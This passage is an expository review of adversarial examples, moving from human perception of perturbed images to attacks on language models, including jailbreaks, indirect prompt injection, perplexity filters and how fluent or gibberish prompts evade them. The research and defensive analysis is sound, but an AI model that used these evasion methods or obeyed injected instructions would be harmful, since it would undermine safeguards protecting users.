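The effect is much larger when the perturbations come from an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. Each perturbation had an L2 size of at most 30, which would shift each colour value by about 20 brightness steps if spread evenly. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in this measure, and random noise of size 30 hardly affects what people see.

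When images were perturbed using a robust ResNet-50, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target class. The results changed little as viewing time varied from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing can't explain them.

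The contrast with Veerabadran and colleagues' result probably arises because participants were asked different questions. Comparing two versions of one picture can reveal a preference of two percentage points that a choice among nine classes won't. The difference between the two networks also fits Ilyas and colleagues' account. An attack on an ordinary network can rely on faint patterns that people hardly use, but an attack on a robust network has to change stronger patterns, such as shapes, that people also use. People were still harder to influence than a second robust network, typically needing about twice as large a change.

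If most viewers call an altered dog a bird, they may not be wrong, because the image may have become a picture of a bird. It would then no longer count as an adversarial example, and neither do the 727 CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues set aside. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw that anyone claiming to have fooled unhurried viewers would need a better standard of truth than the label people give by looking. A forced choice also doesn't show how convincing an image is. When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise, people chose the target class about 70% of the time, although many of the images did not look convincing.

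*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examines how far the similarity between people and robust networks extends. It uses brain scans of people looking at photographs, and concentrates on regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. It reports that perturbations too faint to see reveal brain-like directions of response in models built on robust networks, but not in models built on standard ones. These results concern models of the brain, and the effect of such perturbations on a real brain is still unknown.

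*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used images near the boundaries between a network's classes to study differences between people. Participants took longer to respond to the images on which their answers varied most. Fine-tuning a network on the whole group's answers made it about 4% better at predicting them, and tuning it to one person added about 2%. The label a person gives such an image therefore depends on the person.

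### Can a pattern be useful if people can't see it?

If networks rely on patterns that people barely perceive, it is debatable whether this is a fault. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) approaches the question through a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every green emerald found so far supports the claim that emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. The same emeralds fit the claim that emeralds are grue, yet nobody expects later ones to be blue. The evidence alone doesn't explain why we trust one category and not the other.

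W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us a reason to trust our own categories, but doesn't show that unfamiliar ones would fail. A network that predicts how proteins fold may succeed because it uses patterns that no person would notice. Rejecting those patterns because people wouldn't notice them could mean giving up scientific progress.

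According to Buckner, some of these patterns may be real properties of the world that only a machine can detect, and others may be artefacts of how the machine works. Artefacts can still be useful. A lens flare, for instance, comes from the camera, but it reliably indicates a bright light nearby. Similarly, when engineers approximate a sharp jump in a signal with smooth waves, they get ripples beside it (the Gibbs phenomenon). The ripples aren't in the original signal, but they show where the jump is. Scientists can't tell artefacts from real patterns by testing accuracy on new data, because both can predict well. Buckner therefore calls for a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce, so that scientists know which to remove and which they can use.

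On the opposing view, relying on any pattern that people can't check is a defect, because nobody will know when it stops working. Mouton and colleagues' medical networks give this some support, since the ordinary one lost most of its accuracy on degraded images. Dujmović and colleagues similarly argue that models should ignore features that predict an object's class but play no part in human vision. However, they aim to model human vision, and a network that predicts protein folding doesn't need to have the same limits as human vision.

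The opposing view also confuses whether people can see a pattern with whether they can test it. A doctor may be unable to see a pattern in a scan, but researchers can still test whether it predicts disease in scans from another hospital or machine. Buckner treats "non-robust" as meaning "incomprehensible to humans", but the formal definition covers only what a perturbation can do, so a fragile pattern could still be visible. His distinction between real patterns and artefacts matters much more to a scientist who wants to know what the network has found than to someone defending a classifier, since an attacker can exploit a fragile pattern of either kind.

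### Human inspection as a detector

A person could try to detect adversarial images by looking for the perturbation itself. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether images contained a perturbation of between 1/255 and 8/255. Each person saw ten photographs, each in one unaltered and four perturbed versions, so someone who always answered "perturbed" would be right 80% of the time. Participants could also compare versions of the same photograph. A real inspector would see each image once, among mostly natural ones, and would probably do worse.

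An inspector could not use the small shifts in judgement that Veerabadran and colleagues measured to recognise an adversarial image. Telling a 52% preference from a 50% one takes about 4,900 independent choices, assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the inspector would also need two versions of the image to compare. Guessing the machine's answer doesn't help much either, because Zhou and Firestone's participants had a list of labels to choose from and usually knew that the machine had given surprising answers.

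It works better for the person to ignore the perturbation, label the image and compare that label with the machine's. By definition, this catches every adversarial example, provided the person labels it as expected. It also catches the machine's ordinary mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues' network gets about 6.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images wrong, so if 100 of 100,000 images were successful attacks, a perfect human labeller would also disagree with it on about 6,300 natural images. Each disagreement would be worth correcting, but only about one in 64 would come from an attack, and the person would have to label all 100,000 images, which is the classifier's job.

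Comparing a person's label with the network's fails to expose an adversarial image if the perturbation changes the person's answer too. This is unlikely with an ordinary network, unless the person sees each image for only a fraction of a second. It is more likely with a robust network, because an attacker has to change features that people also notice. Many of the images that Bartoldson and colleagues set aside misled most of the human raters in the same way as the network, so comparing labels would not have detected them.

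## Are adversarial texts any easier to recognise?

People can rarely see an adversarial perturbation in a photograph, but many of the strings that automated attacks produce for language models are obvious gibberish. This seems to make adversarial text easier to detect, but the definition of an adversarial example doesn't fit language models well, so it is less clear than for images what a detector should look for.

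### Defining an attack on text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel by a single brightness step, but can only replace a token with a different one. Even the smallest edit can reverse the meaning, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, so a text with only a few edits may not mean the same thing. Searching for an attack is also harder, because there are no intermediate values between one token and another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible strings of ten tokens.

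In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. One of their main examples is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Attackers have to keep changes to an image small, because a large change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, would change the correct label too. A harmful response is wrong whatever the prompt, so researchers let attackers write anything they like. As a result, there may be no original text to compare the attack with, and there is no standard limit on changes, like 8/255 for images, at which to compare defences.

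Success is also harder to define. A classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but many responses to a prompt can be acceptable, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the responses. According to Rando and colleagues, many of these judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. A defence can also seem more effective than it is because the judge misses some harmful responses. Suppose 100 responses are harmful and the judge recognises 70 of them. A defence that filters responses with the same model will block those 70, and the judge will count no successful attacks, although 30 succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges also become unreliable when the type of attack changes.

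Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain content in every context. An image classifier must never label a cat "guacamole", but it still has to use that label for guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into several harmless questions, so it is hard to define what the model must never produce. For scientific understanding, they recommend studying narrower problems with formal definitions. Success is easier to measure for some prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while doing a task. For instance, researchers can check whether the model sent an email it shouldn't have, but the attacker can still write anything.

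### Perplexity as a mark

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026), which uses it to look for attacks in computer logs, defines it as the exponential of the average cross entropy. For a text of T tokens, this is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

where q is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If a text has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If one of the four has a probability of 1/100,000 instead, the perplexity rises to 100.

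A perplexity filter flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Automated attacks often choose tokens only for their effect on the model, so their output contains many improbable sequences. In a long prompt, more probable tokens can bring the overall perplexity down. If 90 tokens have a probability of 1/10 and ten have a probability of 1/100,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 25. Some filters therefore calculate perplexity separately for short stretches of text. A stretch containing only the ten improbable tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000.

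Perplexity measures how improbable a text's wording is to a language model, not what the text means or what its writer intends. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for the misspelling "This film is goodd". The typo keeps the meaning but raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does. A fluent harmful request can likewise pass a perplexity filter, because its wording is not improbable.

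*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports this pattern for Google's Gemini models, where a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text. The report also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which are naturally improbable. As with image detectors, published filters have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) had already found this weakness in perplexity filters.

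Human readers have similar trouble with fluent attacks. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 16 annotators who knew about the possible attacks looked for signs of them in a language model's responses. They detected 95% to 100% of the attacks that inserted formulaic phrases. When an attack instead changed the model's instructions so that it wrote different but still fluent responses, they flagged 14% of the responses, barely more than the 12% flagged when there was no attack.

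### Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

Gibberish can have a precise effect on a language model. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts that produce nearly the same responses as ordinary ones. They measured the difference between an original prompt p* and a substitute p by

$$d(p^*\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d\mid p^*)-\log P(d\mid p)\big],$$

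where the average is over responses d to the original prompt. The result is zero if both prompts make every response equally likely.

For each of 100 instructions, Melamed and colleagues generated 100 responses with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and asked GPT-4 to guess the instruction from them. They then replaced tokens in GPT-4's guess to make the responses more probable. For the instruction "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a difference of 16.3 from the original. The optimised version, a garbled string that included "stars efect", had a difference of 4.4. In a response of 100 tokens, each token is therefore on average about 15% less likely after GPT-4's guess than after the original instruction, and about 4% less likely after the garbled version.

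The optimised prompts were closer than GPT-4's guesses for 92% of the instructions. This is partly expected, because the search started from those guesses and directly reduced the difference, while GPT-4 had only tried to write a plausible instruction. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, its prompts were closer for just 54%. A penalty for improbable wording made the prompts more fluent, and they were still closer for 81%. So the garbling helped, but most of the effect didn't depend on it.

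The prompts also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave them to 14 models and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original instruction. The share of responses with the top rating ranged from 36% for Claude 3 Haiku to 75% for Gemini Pro, compared with 71% for Vicuna-7B itself. But many of the garbled prompts contain words from the original instruction. The one for "Name two ways to aerate soil" still includes "aerate soil" and "ways", so a model could answer it by picking out the readable parts.

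In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) made 208 strings of ten tokens, each of which made the model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a natural passage did. In 73% of the strings, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation, though this fell to 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. They then replaced the remaining tokens one at a time. Some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, while others were keywords with only a few substitutes, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". They could almost never replace the last token, which usually led naturally into the continuation.

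Tokens that the researchers had judged important had a median of 2 substitutes, against 15 for the rest. The researchers made these judgements after seeing the continuation, so this doesn't show that a person could predict what a string will do. Rakotonirina and colleagues could also delete an average of 61% of the tokens in natural passages without changing the continuation. But shuffling the garbled strings destroyed their effect, so they are not just lists of keywords.

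Melamed and colleagues found that garbled prompts depend more on each token than ordinary prompts do. They tested this by replacing tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word. Rakotonirina and colleagues instead tried 10,000 common tokens as replacements, so they had many more chances to find a harmless one.

### Learning from unnatural language

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, compare such strings to Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features. They started with a natural text, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. They then replaced tokens one by one to make the models Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B more likely to translate the string back into the original text.

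To test whether the strings kept their meaning, the researchers asked ordinary questions about them. One set of 100 texts gave facts about invented people and companies, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The other contained 100 fairly easy mathematics problems. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the shuffled texts as a control.

| Models | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: unnatural | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: unnatural |
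|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Five others, average | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, one of the five | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |

The unnatural strings worked much better than the shuffled texts, even on models not used in the search. The search must therefore have restored some of the information lost in shuffling, such as which number belongs to which object. However, the strings still contain many of the original words, and performance was much worse when Duan and colleagues excluded those words from the search.

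They also kept only the 70% of tokens that most influenced the model and placed random tokens between them. Four models then answered 16% to 28% of the mathematics problems correctly, compared with 41% to 75% for the unnatural strings. This control may be too weak, because the deleted tokens in their example include a number needed for the answer.

In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replacing the instructions with unnatural versions but leaving the answers readable. A grading model rated these models' responses above those of models trained on the natural instructions 49.7% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Much of the benefit of training may come from the answers, though. Across a range of other tests, Gemma-2-9B averaged 60.5% after training on either natural or unnatural instructions, and 58.2% after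 training with no instructions. The instructions mattered more for Llama-3-70B, which averaged 76.0% with natural instructions, 74.8% with unnatural ones and 63.1% with none.

Duan and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence for hidden patterns than the relabelled-image experiment with fixed targets, where the visible content and the perturbation pointed to different labels. Here, the surviving words and any hidden pattern point to the same answer, so the results show that models can recover meaning from very noisy text, but not that they use predictive patterns people can't read.

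### Readable text with an unexpected effect

More recent experiments show that a person can understand every word of a prompt without knowing what it will do. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for fluent instructions that avoided any vocabulary related to the task. Across seven sets of questions, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with such prompts, compared with 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompt. The prompts also helped a model from the OLMo-3 family, but didn't improve on the best general-purpose prompt for two small models. Some of the gain may come from formatting. With the general-purpose prompts, the Qwen model scored at most 83% on simple arithmetic problems, which is low enough to suggest that the scoring missed some correct answers.

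Batorski and colleagues also used prompts to steer models towards wrong answers, or towards always choosing the first option, and these often worked better than a direct order. A perplexity filter is unlikely to flag these prompts, but they were somewhat related to their effects, because the researchers had asked for themes such as misdirection or coming first. Most of the effects were specific to one model and one set of questions, which makes the prompts more like bugs than like patterns that many models share.

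*FlipJev* (2026) studies a case closer to image classification, in which a model called Jev gives its decisions in fixed formats. Fixed suffixes, each added to many documents, changed Jev's answer on 122 of 264 documents that were not used in the search for suffixes. With a boundary instruction, the number rose to 155, though it should have fallen if Jev were obeying the suffixes as commands. The effect depended on particular words in a particular order. In one test, suffixes designed for one answer format changed 37% of the answers in that format but only 3% in another. The suffixes resemble the universal perturbations that fool an image classifier on most photographs, except that a person can see them.

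### Which conclusions carry over from images

The clearest parallel with images is that a telltale feature can come from a particular attack without being common to adversarial inputs in general. Gibberish reveals some automated attacks on text, much as non-zero border pixels revealed attacks on MNIST, but attackers can avoid producing either. Adversarial texts also transfer between models, but this is weaker evidence of a shared hidden pattern than it is for images, because two models may be responding to the same words left intact by the attack.

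Cherepanova and Zou (2024) found in *Talking Nonsense* that gibberish prompts often made a chosen response more probable than natural prompts did. Carlini and Wagner found a similar effect with images, where altered images often looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of their original class. In both cases, an input that looks wrong or unremarkable to a person can be an unusually strong cue for the model.

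Results that depend on distance carry over only to some text tasks. Tramèr's proof would apply to a text classifier if the attacker could make only a limited number of edits, because edit distance obeys the triangle inequality. It doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which have no such limit and no single correct response. For the same reasons, there is no standard equivalent of robust accuracy for chat models. Theorems on prompt filters cover some jailbreaks, but only for specially constructed models.

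The main claim about images, that perturbations contain real but fragile patterns, remains largely untested for text. A direct test would train a new classifier on texts whose visible meaning contradicts their labels, such as favourable film reviews altered so that an existing classifier labels them unfavourable. If the new classifier did well on ordinary reviews, it could not have learned to do so from the visible meaning of its training texts. It is also unclear whether the studies of unreadable prompts apply to current models, since all the models in Duan and colleagues' main test date from 2024 or earlier.

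Researchers have only begun to test the superposition account on text. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the internal features of ordinary and adversarially trained language models. As with Gorton and Lewis's image networks, any difference between the two kinds of model could come from other effects of adversarial training.
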